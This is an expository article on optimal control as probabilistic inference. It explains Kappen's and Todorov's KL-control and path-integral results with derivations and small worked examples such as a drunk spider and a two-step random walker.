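# Optimal control as probabilistic inference: Kappen's equivalence, its assumptions and its limits

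## Background: controlling a noisy system and inferring a hidden one

Optimal control means finding how to steer a system over time at the least cost. Probabilistic inference means using a model and some evidence to work out what to believe about something unobserved. For one class of systems, the two calculations give the same answer. Steering optimally gives the system's possible histories exactly the probabilities that Bayes' rule would give them if low cost were treated as a kind of evidence.

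Much of the subject goes back to Bert Kappen, a physicist at Radboud University Nijmegen. In *A linear theory for control of non-linear stochastic systems* (2005), he showed that, for a class of continuous-time systems with random noise, one can compute the optimal control by averaging over uncontrolled trajectories. *The response field approach to path integral control* (2026) traces the method to his 2005 work. Kappen, Vicenç Gómez and Manfred Opper later recast discrete-time control directly as an inference problem in *Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem*, which circulated from 2009 and appeared in a journal in 2012.

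### Steering a noisy system

A control problem has a state, which is everything about the system that affects its future, and an action, which is whatever the controller can do to the system. *Bridging Control, Inference, Transport, and Thermodynamics* (Blumenthal, Claussen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a rocket, whose state is its position, velocity and remaining fuel, and whose action is its thrust. A path cost accumulates along the way, and there may also be an end cost. Kappen's tutorial, *An introduction to stochastic control theory, path integrals and reinforcement learning*, gives the example of a hunter throwing a spear, where the path cost is the energy the muscles burn and the end cost depends on whether the spear kills the animal, wounds it or misses. The horizon is the period over which costs count.

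The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) defines a finite-horizon Markov decision process by a set of states, a set of actions, a number of steps, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward for each action in each state. "Markov" means that the next state depends on the past only through the present one. A reward r is a cost R with the sign reversed, so maximising reward is the same as minimising cost. A policy specifies, for every state and step, which action to take or the probability of taking each action. A trajectory is the whole sequence of states the system passes through.

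Controlling a noisy system requires a policy rather than a list of actions, because nobody knows in advance which states will come up. Noise can also change which route is best. Kappen's *Path integrals and symmetry breaking for optimal control theory* (2005) illustrates this with a spider walking home from a bar, with a lake in the way and a narrow bridge across it. A sober spider should take the bridge, which is shorter. A drunk one sways at random and may well fall in, so it should walk around the lake.

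We can turn the story into a two-step problem with invented numbers. In the first step, the spider heads for either the bridge or the shore path, at a cost of 1. In the second, it goes home from wherever it ended up. The walk from the shore path costs 3. From the bridge, the spider can cross at a cost of 1, or turn back and go around at a cost of 6. Falling into the water costs a further 20. A sober spider always ends up where it aimed. A drunk spider ends up at the other place in the first step with probability 0.2, and if it tries to cross the bridge, it falls in with probability 0.3.

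The way to solve this is to start with the last decision. At the bridge, crossing costs the drunk spider 1 + 0.3 × 20 = 7 on average, and turning back costs 6, so it should turn back. The least expected cost still to pay from the bridge is therefore 6, and from the shore path it is 3. Control theorists call this quantity the cost-to-go, or the value function. Once the spider has it for both places, the first decision is easy:

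- Aim for the bridge: 1 + 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 3 = 6.4
- Aim for the shore: 1 + 0.2 × 6 + 0.8 × 3 = 4.6

So the drunk spider should aim for the shore. For the sober spider, the same arithmetic gives 2 by the bridge and 4 by the shore. The drunk spider's policy also covers what to do at the bridge, since it may stagger there while trying to avoid it.

Write J(x, t) for the cost-to-go from state x at time t, and p(x′ | x, u) for the probability that action u leads from x to x′. The general rule is then

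J(x, t) = min over u of [ R(x, u, t) + Σ p(x′ | x, u) J(x′, t + 1) ],

where the sum runs over the possible next states x′. This is the Bellman equation, and solving it from the last step back to the first is dynamic programming, which Richard Bellman developed in the 1950s. The gain is considerable: a search over whole policies becomes a series of one-step choices.

As Kappen points out in the tutorial, the computation grows in proportion to the horizon and to the number of states and actions, but the number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables that describe the system. In one example from Kappen and colleagues, ten hunters move on a grid of 400 cells, so the group has 400¹⁰, or about 10²⁶, possible arrangements. The calculation cannot skip the states that will never matter, because it does not determine which state comes next until it has found the best action. Continuous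 systems are no easier, since a computer must first divide each variable's range into a grid.

A few kinds of problem can be solved without a table over all states. If the dynamics are linear and the costs quadratic, the cost-to-go has a simple form that can be found by solving a few ordinary differential equations. If there is no noise, Lev Pontryagin's method follows individual trajectories instead. But as the spider example shows, a solution to the noiseless problem can fail when noise is present. For other problems, people usually approximate the cost-to-go with a function that has a manageable number of adjustable parameters.

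### Inferring a hidden trajectory

Now suppose the spider is too drunk to steer at all. It drifts to the bridge or the shore path with equal probability. It gets home 60% of the time from the bridge and 90% from the shore path. The next morning, a friend finds it at home and wants to work out which way it came.

Before looking, the friend gives each route a probability of 0.5, which is the prior. The likelihood is the probability of the evidence under each hypothesis, here 0.6 for the bridge and 0.9 for the shore. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior by its likelihood and rescales the products so that they add up to one. The products are 0.30 and 0.45, which sum to 0.75, so the posterior is 0.4 for the bridge and 0.6 for the shore. The sum, 0.75, is the probability the friend should have given beforehand to finding the spider at home.

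A graphical model is a diagram of such a problem, with a node for each uncertain quantity and a link wherever one depends directly on another. The spider's model is a chain from the start, to the bridge or shore, to the final place. Most problems that unfold in time are longer chains. Kappen and colleagues use "clamping" to mean fixing a variable at a known value, as the friend does with the final place.

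On a long chain it would be hopeless to list every trajectory and weigh each one. The remedy is to pass information backward from the end. Let q(x′ | x) be the probability that the unsteered system moves from x to x′, and let β(x, t) be the probability of ending in the observed final state, given that the system is in state x at time t. At the final time β is 1 for the observed state and 0 for all others. Before that,

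β(x, t) = Σ q(x′ | x) β(x′, t + 1).

These numbers are the backward messages. For the spider they are 0.6 at the bridge, 0.9 at the shore path and 0.75 at the start. They give the posterior one step at a time, because the probability of moving from x to x′, given the outcome, is q(x′ | x) β(x′, t + 1) / β(x, t). For the step from the bar to the shore path, this is 0.5 × 0.9 / 0.75 = 0.6, as before. A solved problem in *Pen and Paper Exercises in Machine Learning* (2022) shows that the posterior over trajectories is also a Markov chain, so one can draw complete trajectories from it by stepping forward with these revised probabilities.

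If there is evidence along the way, such as a noisy sighting at each step, the recursion includes one more factor, the likelihood of that sighting. Combining the backward messages with forward messages that carry the earlier evidence gives the probability of each state at an intermediate time. This procedure is the forward-backward algorithm. *An Introduction to Conditional Random Fields* (2010) explains its efficiency by the distributive law, which allows each sum to be moved as far inside the product as possible. With N states and T steps, the algorithm takes on the order of N²T operations, according to *Entropy Semiring Forward-backward Algorithm for HMM Entropy Computation* (2011). For ten states and twenty steps, that is about 2,000 operations, compared with 10²⁰ trajectories to list. Nuel's *Tutorial on Exact Belief Propagation in Bayesian Networks* (2012) extends the same forward and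 backward quantities from chains to more general networks, where the method is called message passing or belief propagation.

Comparing one distribution with another calls for a measure of how far apart they are, and here that measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For distributions p and q over the same finite set of outcomes,

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(x) log [ p(x) / q(x) ].

The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are equal. Suppose the unsteered spider picks the bridge or the shore with probability 0.5 each, and a steered one picks the bridge with probability 0.1 and the shore with probability 0.9. With natural logarithms, the divergence of the steered choice from the unsteered one is 0.1 × log 0.2 + 0.9 × log 1.8, or about 0.37. Swapping the two distributions gives about 0.51, so the divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense.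 If p gives positive probability to an outcome that has zero probability under q, the divergence is infinite.

*Math for AI safety* (2026) interprets KL(p ‖ q) as the average extra surprise of an observer who expects q when the outcomes come from p. Blumenthal and colleagues give another interpretation, based on Sanov's theorem. The chance that N independent draws from q happen to look like draws from p shrinks roughly as exp(−N × KL). The chance that a hundred unsteered spiders split ten to ninety by luck is therefore roughly 10⁻¹⁶.

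Blumenthal and colleagues show that, of all the distributions that give an observed event probability one, the Bayesian posterior is closest to the prior in KL divergence. Its divergence from the prior is minus the logarithm of the event's prior probability, so it is larger when the evidence was less likely. For the spider found at home, it is −log 0.75, about 0.29.

This suggests a way to approximate the posterior when it is too hard to compute exactly, as it often is in large models. Variational inference turns the calculation into an optimisation by choosing a family of manageable distributions and searching for the member with the smallest KL divergence to the posterior. Computing that divergence directly would require the posterior, so one instead minimises the variational free energy, which equals the divergence minus the logarithm of the probability of the evidence and requires only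 the prior and the likelihood. The free energy is 0.308 if the friend keeps a guess of 0.5 and 0.5, and reaches its minimum of 0.288 at the true posterior. If the family includes every distribution, the minimiser is the posterior itself. Otherwise it is the member nearest the posterior, and how near that is depends on the family.

### Two backward passes

The Bellman equation and the backward messages are similar. Both assign a number to every state at the end of the problem, then work back one step at a time by combining the numbers of the states that could come next. Each state's number summarizes everything about the future that matters from that state on.

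Conditioned systems also behave somewhat as if someone were steering them. The friend's probability for the shore path rises from 0.5 to 0.6, although the spider did not steer toward it. Blumenthal and colleagues give a continuous example, the Brownian bridge. A particle wanders at random from a known starting point, and one considers only the trajectories that reach a chosen target y at time 1. Among those, the particle at position x at time t has an average drift of (y − x)/(1 − t), the remaining distance divided by the remaining time. No force acts on the particle, but a controller could sensibly apply the same push to bring it to the target.

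The two recursions still differ, however. Costs add up along a trajectory while probabilities multiply, but taking logarithms removes this difference by turning products into sums. The minimum in the Bellman equation is harder to remove, because control involves choosing actions, while inference only averages over what might have happened. An ordinary Markov decision process always has a best policy that involves no randomness, as Chen and colleagues note, whereas a posterior usually spreads its probability over several possibilities. For example, the drunk spider that can steer should always aim for the shore, but the friend's posterior leaves a 40% chance that the spider came by the bridge. The friend's calculation also contains no costs.

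People had noticed the connection well before Kappen. It is exact in the linear-quadratic case. Kappen and colleagues explain that the value function in the Bellman equation is then, up to sign conventions, the logarithm of the backward message in the Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating the state of a linear system from noisy measurements. In decision theory, *Decision Making Using Probabilistic Inference Methods* (Shachter and Peot, 1992) adapted inference algorithms to decision problems drawn as graphical models. Kappen and colleagues object that this approach does not extend efficiently to decisions over many steps, except where the problem has the structure of a Markov decision process. The difficulty again comes from the minimum, because one cannot freely swap the order of minimising over actions and summing over states.

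For a given system and its costs, optimal control is equivalent to inference if there is a probabilistic model, and evidence to condition it on, whose posterior over trajectories is exactly the distribution of trajectories under optimal control. The backward messages must also determine the cost-to-go. There is no reason to expect this equivalence for control problems in general. Kappen and colleagues obtain it by restricting the problem to what they call KL control, in which the cost of steering is based on the KL divergence between the controlled system and the same system without control.

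## The exact result in discrete time: optimal control as a posterior over trajectories

In KL control, the controller sets the transition probabilities directly, rather than choosing from a list of actions that each have a cost, as in an ordinary control problem. With the KL cost, the minimum in the Bellman equation has a simple formula, and the optimal behaviour is a posterior over trajectories.

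### Paying to change the odds

Let q(x′ | x) be the passive dynamics on a finite set of states. At each step the controller replaces q with transition probabilities p(x′ | x) of its own choosing. If the system is in state x at time t and moves to x′, the controller pays

log [ p(x′ | x) / q(x′ | x) ] + R(x, t).

The state cost R can be any function of the state and the time. At the final time T there is no further move, so the cost is only R(x, T).

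Emanuel Todorov introduced this class of problems in *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems* (2006) and interpreted the first term as a price. Before each step, the controller sets a price for every possible next state. It then pays the price of the state that occurs, or collects money if the price is negative. The price is log p/q, so it is positive for states the controller has made more likely than they were under q and negative for states it has made less likely. The average price under p is the KL divergence of p from q, which is never negative and is zero only if the controller leaves q unchanged.

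The divergence is infinite if p gives positive probability to a move that has zero probability under q, so the controller cannot do anything that could never happen by chance, such as jump straight to its goal.

Todorov's *Efficient computation of optimal actions* (2009) gives a small example. A coin is fair if left alone, heads costs 1, and tails costs nothing. Leaving the coin alone costs 0.5 on average. Rigging it to always land tails costs log 2, or about 0.69. The lowest total cost, 0.38, comes from biasing the coin to land heads 27% of the time. Unlike in an ordinary Markov decision process, the best controller is random, because making the outcome certain adds a control cost.

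### From total cost to a posterior

Write τ for a whole trajectory x₀, x₁, …, x_T from a given starting state, and p(τ) and q(τ) for its probability with and without control. Each of these is a product of transition probabilities. The logarithms of the one-step ratios therefore add up to the logarithm of a single ratio, log [ p(τ) / q(τ) ]. Write R(τ) for the sum of the state costs along τ. The total expected cost is then

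C(p) = Σ p(τ) { log [ p(τ) / q(τ) ] + R(τ) } = KL(p ‖ q) + ⟨R⟩,

where the sum runs over trajectories and ⟨R⟩ is the expected state cost under p.

The next step is to move R inside the logarithm. Since R(τ) = −log exp(−R(τ)),

C(p) = Σ p(τ) log [ p(τ) / ψ(τ) ], with ψ(τ) = q(τ) exp(−R(τ)).

Kappen and colleagues write this as KL(p ‖ ψ), although ψ is only a set of positive weights, which need not add up to one. Their sum is the partition function,

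Z = Σ ψ(τ) = Σ q(τ) exp(−R(τ)),

and dividing by it produces a proper distribution, p*(τ) = ψ(τ)/Z. Putting Z p* in place of ψ in the cost gives

C(p) = KL(p ‖ p*) − log Z.

The term −log Z does not depend on the controller. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when p = p*. The optimal distribution over trajectories is therefore p* = q exp(−R)/Z, and the optimal cost is −log Z.

Kappen and colleagues reach the same answer by differentiating C with a Lagrange multiplier that keeps the probabilities summing to one. The form above, which *Reinforcement Learning, Optimal Control, and Bayesian Filtering in Data Assimilation* (2026) uses, also shows that for any p the controller picks, C exceeds its minimum by exactly KL(p ‖ p*).

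Kappen and colleagues call the formula for the optimal cost surprising, and it is a little odd. Z is an average of exp(−R) over *uncontrolled* trajectories, so someone who doesn't know how to steer the system well can still let it run many times and estimate the optimal cost from that average.

With finitely many states, the proof requires only that at least one trajectory possible under q has a finite cost. On infinite sets, an optimum may not exist. *Explicit solution of relative entropy weighted control* (2012) gives an example where the outcome is a positive number ω with density exp(−ω), and the cost is −ω. The factor exp(−R) then cancels the density, so Z is infinite and the controller can make its total cost arbitrarily low. Even a finite Z does not guarantee an optimum, because the divergence of p* from q may be infinite. In that case, *Reinforcement Learning, Optimal Control, and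 Bayesian Filtering in Data Assimilation* shows that some controllers come arbitrarily close to −log Z, but none attains it.

### The optimal step

We still need to check that the controller can produce p*. The controller chooses transition probabilities one step at a time, using only the current state and the time, and cannot directly assign a probability to each complete trajectory.

The backward messages settle the matter. Define

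β(x, T) = exp(−R(x, T)),

β(x, t) = exp(−R(x, t)) Σ q(x′ | x) β(x′, t + 1).

This is the same recursion as for a hidden trajectory with an observation at each step, except that exp(−R) replaces the observation's likelihood. Each message is the average of exp(−remaining cost) over uncontrolled trajectories that start from x at time t. The message at the starting state equals Z.

Like the posterior over a hidden trajectory, p* is a Markov chain, because the factors that belong to the past are common to every possible next move and cancel. Its transition probabilities are

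p*(x′ | x, t) = q(x′ | x) β(x′, t + 1) / Σ q(y | x) β(y, t + 1),

where the sum runs over all possible next states y. The controller can produce p* by using them at each step. Starting the whole argument again from state x at time t shows that the cost-to-go is J(x, t) = −log β(x, t).

The formula has two factors. The message β depends on the destination, not on the current state x, and is large for states with low future costs. The passive probability q is how likely the system is to move to that destination from x without control. Kappen and colleagues point out an extreme case: if the passive system is equally likely to move from any state to any other, the optimal step depends only on the immediate costs of the possible next states. Looking further ahead doesn't help, because every next state gives the same access to later states.

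*Reinforcement Learning, Optimal Control, and Bayesian Filtering in Data Assimilation* warns against confusing this problem with one in which the controller has a fixed set of actions. Such a controller may not be able to produce p*, because it can reach only some distributions over trajectories. If the cost still has the form KL(p ‖ q) + ⟨R⟩, the optimal choice is the reachable distribution with the smallest divergence from p*, and its cost exceeds the unrestricted minimum by that divergence.

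### A two-step walker

A walker starts at 0 and takes two steps, each of +1 or −1. Without control, both directions have probability 1/2. Ending at +2 is free, while ending anywhere else costs ln 5, or about 1.609. There are no other state costs. At the final time, then, the message is 1 at +2 and 0.2 at 0 and −2. Working backward:

- At +1 after one step: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6
- At −1 after one step: 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.2
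- At the start: Z = 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.4

The optimal first step goes up with probability 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.4 = 3/4. From +1, the second step goes up with probability 0.5 × 1 / 0.6 = 5/6. From −1, it goes up with probability 1/2, as it would without control, because +2 is out of reach and control can no longer improve the outcome.

With only four trajectories, it is easy to check this against the general formula:

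| Trajectory | q | exp(−R) | ψ | p* = ψ/Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| up, up | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.625 |
| up, down | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.125 |
| down, up | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.125 |
| down, down | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.125 |

The transition probabilities agree, since 3/4 × 5/6 = 0.625.

The optimal cost is −ln 0.4, or 0.916, which is the sum of the KL cost and the expected state cost. The first step has a divergence of 0.131 from a fair coin. The second has a divergence of 0.243 if the walker is at +1, which happens three quarters of the time, and zero if it is at −1. The KL cost is therefore 0.131 + 0.75 × 0.243 = 0.313. The walker misses +2 with probability 0.375, so the expected state cost is 0.375 × 1.609 = 0.604. The two costs add up to 0.916, apart from rounding.

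Other controllers do worse than the optimum, by the amount the formula predicts. A controller that does nothing has no KL cost, but its expected state cost is 0.75 × 1.609 = 1.207. One that forces the walker up both times has no state cost, but its KL cost is ln 4 = 1.386, so its total cost is higher than that of doing nothing. The divergence of "always up" from p* is −ln 0.625 = 0.470, which equals the difference between its cost of 1.386 and the optimal cost of 0.916.

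The optimal controller's total cost is the same however the walk turns out. If the walker reaches +2, the control costs sum to ln(0.625/0.25) = 0.916 and the end cost is zero. If the walker ends anywhere else, the control costs sum to ln(0.125/0.25) = −0.693 and the end cost is 1.609, so the total is again 0.916. The total is constant across trajectories in every KL control problem, because p* = q exp(−R)/Z implies that log(p*/q) + R equals −log Z on every trajectory that has nonzero probability under p*.

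### Adding a temperature

So far the KL cost and the state cost have had equal weight. To change the balance, multiply the KL term by a positive number λ, the temperature, so that the cost is λ KL(p ‖ q) + ⟨R⟩. Dividing everything by λ turns this back into the original problem with R/λ in place of R. The solution is therefore

p*(τ) = q(τ) exp(−R(τ)/λ) / Z, with Z = Σ q(τ) exp(−R(τ)/λ),

and the optimal cost is −λ log Z. For the walker:

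| λ | First step up | Ends at +2 | Optimal cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 1.07 |
| 10 | 0.52 | 0.28 | 1.18 |

At a high temperature, control is heavily penalized, so the walker moves almost as it would if left alone. At a low temperature, it heads for +2 nearly every time. *Model Predictive Path Integral Control as Preconditioned Gradient Descent* (2026) treats a closely related problem, in which the controller draws a whole sequence of controls at once. It states that as the temperature goes to zero, the optimal distribution concentrates on the sequences with the least cost. In the continuous-time version of KL control, λ ties the cost of control to the strength of the noise, so it cannot be chosen freely.

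### What the "evidence" is

To see why p* counts as a posterior, imagine a bell that rings at the end of the walk with probability exp(−R). It always rings if the walker is at +2, and one time in five otherwise. A listener who can't see the walker knows that it moves at random and hears the bell. For that listener, the prior probability of "up, up" is 0.25, and the likelihood of the bell given that path is 1. The overall probability of the bell is 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.4. By Bayes' rule, the posterior probability of "up, up" is 0.25/0.4 = 0.625, the same number as before.

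Each part of the control problem has a counterpart in Bayesian inference. The passive dynamics q are the prior over trajectories, exp(−R) is the likelihood, Z is the probability of the evidence, and the optimal cost is −log Z. One could control the walker optimally by brute force, generating many random walks, discarding those for which the bell doesn't ring, and copying one of the rest at random. Of a thousand walks, the bell would ring for about 400, and about 250 of those would have ended at +2.

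When costs are incurred at every step, there is one yes-or-no event per step, and we condition on all of them occurring. Todorov's *General duality between optimal control and estimation* (2008) uses much the same construction. It pairs the control problem with a hidden Markov model that has a binary measurement at each step, and sets the state cost equal to minus the logarithm of the probability of one particular reading. If every measurement gives that reading, the exponentiated negative cost-to-go is proportional to the backward message. A negative R would make exp(−R) greater than one, so it could not be a probability. With finitely many states, adding a large enough constant to every cost fixes this, since it changes the total cost but not p*.

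But there is no bell. In *Efficient computation of optimal actions*, Todorov calls exp(−R) the likelihood of "some unspecified measurements". The mathematics is the same as in real inference, but the posterior means something different. When the friend in the earlier example finds the spider at home, the posterior of 0.6 for the shore path is a degree of belief about something that has already happened. The walker's 5/6 is how often the best controller makes the walker step up. Using this probability does not require believing that the walker will reach +2 or having any evidence about it.

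In the spider example, certain evidence corresponds to zero cost for ending up at home and infinite cost for ending up anywhere else. Suppose a controller can now adjust the spider's drift at the KL cost. Then exp(−R) is 1 at home and 0 elsewhere, so p* is the friend's posterior, and the controller's KL cost is 0.29, the divergence of that posterior from the prior. The controller has to raise the chance of getting home from the bridge from 60% to 100%. It has this unusual degree of control because it can set every transition probability, including those that an ordinary model would treat as luck.

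The correspondence also holds for controllers that are not optimal. The cost of any trajectory distribution p is its variational free energy as an approximation to the posterior, so a controller that approximates the posterior less well has a higher cost.

### What Todorov had already shown

Todorov had most of these results before 2012, but he reached them by a different route. He started from the Bellman equation, which for this class of problems is

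J(x, t) = R(x, t) + min over p of Σ p(x′ | x) { log [ p(x′ | x) / q(x′ | x) ] + J(x′, t + 1) }.

Substituting J = −log β turns the sum into Σ p log [ p / (qβ) ]. This has the same form as the total cost above, but for a single step, so its minimum is −log Σ qβ. Exponentiating both sides gives the recursion for β, which has no minimization and is linear in β, hence the name "linearly solvable".

In the 2006 paper, Todorov concentrated on problems that continue until the system reaches a goal state. For these problems, the recursion becomes a set of linear equations with one unknown per state, which can be solved without guessing a policy and improving it. He used this method to find shortest paths in a graph. The passive dynamics are a random walk on the graph, and every state except the goal has the same cost ρ. Control costs on a finite graph are bounded, so if ρ is large, the cost-to-go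 divided by ρ is close to the number of steps to the goal. In the 2009 paper, he tested the method on a map of internet routers with 190,914 nodes. With ρ = 40, rounding this ratio down gave every path length correctly, and the method was about five times faster than dynamic programming adapted to the same task.

Linearity also lets us combine solutions, as Todorov showed in *Compositionality of optimal control laws* (2009). Suppose a new problem differs from several old ones only in its final cost, and its exp(−final cost) is a weighted sum of theirs. Then its messages are the same weighted sum of the old messages. Its optimal controller is a mixture of the old optimal controllers, and each old controller's share in a given state is proportional to its weight times its message there.

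For example, we can mix the walker's problem equally with its mirror image, in which −2 is the free ending. In the new problem, finishing at either end costs −ln 0.6, or 0.51, and finishing at 0 still costs 1.61. At +1, the message is 0.6 in the original problem and 0.2 in the mirror image, so their controllers get shares of 3/4 and 1/4. The original controller goes up from +1 with probability 5/6, and the mirror-image controller with probability 1/2. The mixture therefore goes up with probability 3/4 × 5/6 + 1/4 × 1/2 = 3/4. Solving the new problem directly gives the same answer.

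The interpretation of the Bellman equation as message passing comes from Todorov's 2008 paper, as Kappen and colleagues acknowledge. Todorov also explains there why Kalman's duality for the linear-quadratic case had been so hard to generalise. Kalman matched the curvature matrix of the cost-to-go with the covariance of the estimate, but if probabilities are exponentiated negative costs, the curvature should correspond to the *inverse* of the covariance. Todorov rebuilt the duality on that basis and extended it to non-linear and discrete systems. Every estimation problem of the standard kind he considers has a matching control problem, but his duality gives a matching estimation problem only for a special class of control problems. He conjectured that the others may have none.

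### What the 2012 paper added

Todorov had found a KL divergence inside the Bellman equation, between one time step and the next. Kappen and colleagues modestly describe their contribution as finding one in the total cost, without first writing down a Bellman equation.

Even this is only partly new. *Efficient computation of optimal actions*, published in July 2009, the same year that Kappen and colleagues first circulated their paper, already expresses the exponentiated negative cost-to-go as an average over uncontrolled trajectories. It also treats the optimal distribution over trajectories as the posterior in a smoothing problem, which means inferring a whole sequence of states from a whole sequence of measurements. The underlying mathematics is older still, and *Notes on the Reward Representation of Posterior Updates* (2026) calls its variational foundations classical. Kappen and colleagues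 were also not the first to describe control in terms of distributions over trajectories. *Unifying Entropy Regularization in Optimal Control* (2025) points to a 1996 approach by Miroslav Kárný, in which the designer prescribes the desired distribution and then looks for a policy that matches it, whereas in KL control the designer supplies only q and R, which determine the desired distribution.

The 2012 derivation mainly changes which methods one thinks of using. A Bellman equation naturally leads one to approximate the cost-to-go. But when a state has many components, such as the joints of a robot arm or the members of a group, the cost-to-go generally couples all of them, even if each one moves independently and each cost involves only a few. The weights ψ keep that structure, because they are a product of small factors if q is a product of one factor per component and R is a sum of terms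 that each involve a few components. This product is an ordinary graphical model, and the optimal first move is one of its marginal probabilities, which inference algorithms typically compute. Todorov had suggested in 2008 that variational methods and belief propagation might carry over to control. Kappen and colleagues applied belief propagation and a generalisation of it to block-stacking and hunting problems, some of them too large to solve exactly.

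## The continuous-time version: path integral control

The walker could choose the probability of every move directly, but a drone controls only its motors, and its motion depends on the sum of their push and the wind's. Kappen posed the continuous-time problem for systems of this kind in his 2005 letter, *Linear Theory for Control of Nonlinear Stochastic Systems*, and gave more detail in his longer paper on the drunken spider. The solution has the same form as in discrete time, although the controller seems to have much less freedom.

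### Pushing a system that noise also pushes

In one dimension, the state x changes over a short time dt by

dx = f(x, t) dt + g(x, t) (u dt + dξ).

The drift f describes how the system moves without control or noise. The control u is a push, and dξ is a random kick with mean zero and variance ν dt, independent of all earlier kicks. The same factor g converts both pushes and kicks into motion. Independent kicks partly cancel, so when g is 1 they move the system a typical distance of √(νT) in a time T. Setting u to zero gives the passive dynamics q.

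The controller observes x and chooses u to minimise the expected value of

φ(x(t₁)) + ∫ [ R(x, t) + λu²/(2ν) ] dt,

where t₁ is the end time, φ is the end cost, and R is now a state cost per unit of time. With several state variables, ν becomes a covariance matrix and the control cost becomes (λ/2) uᵀν⁻¹u, or simply ½ uᵀν⁻¹u when λ is 1.

The functions f, g, R and φ can be arbitrarily complicated. Only the control is restricted. It must enter the dynamics additively, its cost must be quadratic, and the same amount of control must cost less where the noise is stronger.

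### How the equation becomes linear

The Bellman equation still holds over each short interval dt. Expanding the next state's cost-to-go to first order in dt means keeping the second derivative of J, because the average of dx² is g²ν dt, which is as large as the other terms. The result is the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation. With primes for derivatives with respect to x,

−∂J/∂t = min over u of [ R + λu²/(2ν) + (f + gu) J′ + ½g²ν J″ ].

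The expression in brackets is quadratic in u, so its minimum is easy to find: u = −(gν/λ) J′. The controller pushes downhill on the cost-to-go. Putting this back gives

−∂J/∂t = R + f J′ + ½g²ν J″ − (g²ν/2λ) (J′)².

The minimisation has gone, but it has left a squared term behind, which makes the equation non-linear. Now substitute J = −λ log ψ. The last two terms become

½g²ν J″ = −½λg²ν ψ″/ψ + ½λg²ν (ψ′/ψ)²,

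−(g²ν/2λ) (J′)² = −½λg²ν (ψ′/ψ)².

The two squares cancel. Multiplying what remains by −ψ/λ gives

−∂ψ/∂t = −(R/λ) ψ + f ψ′ + ½g²ν ψ″,

with ψ = exp(−φ/λ) at the end time. Every term contains ψ or one of its derivatives exactly once, so the equation is linear.

One squared term is the reduction in cost from steering, and its size depends on the control cost. The other comes from the curvature of the logarithm, and its size depends on the noise. They cancel only because the control cost is inversely proportional to the noise. The control cost in Kappen's longer paper is at first an arbitrary quadratic, and the terms cancel only if it satisfies this relation.

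### An average over uncontrolled trajectories

The function ψ is the continuous-time version of the backward message β. Write R(τ) for the end cost plus the accumulated state cost along a trajectory τ that starts from x at time t. Then

ψ(x, t) = ⟨exp(−R(τ)/λ)⟩,

where the average is over uncontrolled trajectories. This is the Feynman–Kac formula. To see why it solves the equation, split off the first instant: ψ(x, t) must equal exp(−R dt/λ) times the average of ψ at the next state. That is the discrete recursion with a step of length dt, and expanding it to first order in dt gives the linear equation above.

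Kappen also describes the average in terms of a population of particles. Many particles start at x and drift and diffuse without control. Each is removed at a rate of R/λ, so removal is faster where R is larger. Each particle that survives to the end counts exp(−φ/λ), and each removed particle counts zero. The average over all the particles released is ψ. A controller that needs only the cost-to-go from its present state can therefore estimate it by simulating forward from there, instead of working backward over all possible states.

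The name "path integral" comes from physics, where Richard Feynman calculated quantum probabilities by summing over all the paths a particle might take. Suppose g is 1. Then the probability density of an uncontrolled path is proportional to exp(−A/λ), where A is the integral of (λ/2ν)(dx/dt − f)². A is also the control cost of forcing a noiseless system along the same path. So ψ is a sum over all paths of exp(−S/λ), where S, which physicists call the action, is the total cost of following the path without noise. Kappen warns in his tutorial that noisy paths have no well-defined velocity, so dx/dt is shorthand for a calculation with many small steps.

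The formula for the control is perhaps the most surprising part of the 2005 letter:

u*(x, t) dt = ⟨dξ exp(−R(τ)/λ)⟩ / ⟨exp(−R(τ)/λ)⟩.

Here dξ is the first kick of each uncontrolled trajectory. The best push is the average first kick, with more weight on trajectories that turned out to be cheap. For example, suppose λ is 1 and four simulated trajectories begin with these kicks over a time of 0.1:

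| First kick | Total cost | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| +0.3 | 0.2 | 0.82 |
| +0.1 | 1.0 | 0.37 |
| −0.2 | 1.5 | 0.22 |
| −0.4 | 3.0 | 0.05 |

The plain average of the kicks is −0.05, but the weighted average is +0.15, so the estimated control is 0.15/0.1, or about 1.5. A real estimate would need many more trajectories.

The formula follows from the posterior p*. The first kick averages zero under q but not under p*, because p* gives more weight to trajectories that started in a helpful direction. The control has to supply the difference for the controlled system to move, on average, as it would under p*.

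### Why this is the discrete result with very short steps

Over a short step, the passive dynamics give the next state a distribution that is nearly Gaussian, with mean x + f dt and variance g²ν dt. A push u moves the mean by gu dt and leaves the variance unchanged. The KL divergence between two Gaussians with equal variance is the squared difference of their means divided by twice the variance, which here is

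(gu dt)² / (2g²ν dt) = u² dt/(2ν).

Multiplied by λ, this KL divergence equals the quadratic control cost, so penalizing control is the same as penalizing changes to the path probabilities. The continuous-time problem is therefore a case of KL control.

But here the controller can only shift the mean of the next state's distribution, not reshape it. Todorov explains why this restriction doesn't make the control any worse. The optimal step multiplies the passive distribution by ψ. Over a short enough step, the passive distribution is so narrow that log ψ is nearly linear across it, and multiplying a Gaussian by the exponential of a linear function shifts it without changing its width. The shift is the variance times the slope of log ψ, which gives u = gν ψ′/ψ. This is the same control as before, since J = −λ log ψ.

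Girsanov's theorem makes the comparison for whole trajectories. Blumenthal and colleagues explain it as a relabelling of the noise. Suppose the controlled system receives kicks dξ. The same trajectory could have happened without control if the kicks had been dξ + u dt. The ratio of the trajectory's probabilities with and without control is therefore the ratio of the probabilities of two sequences of kicks. Since the kicks are Gaussian,

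log [ p(τ)/q(τ) ] = ∫ u²/(2ν) dt + ∫ (u/ν) dξ.

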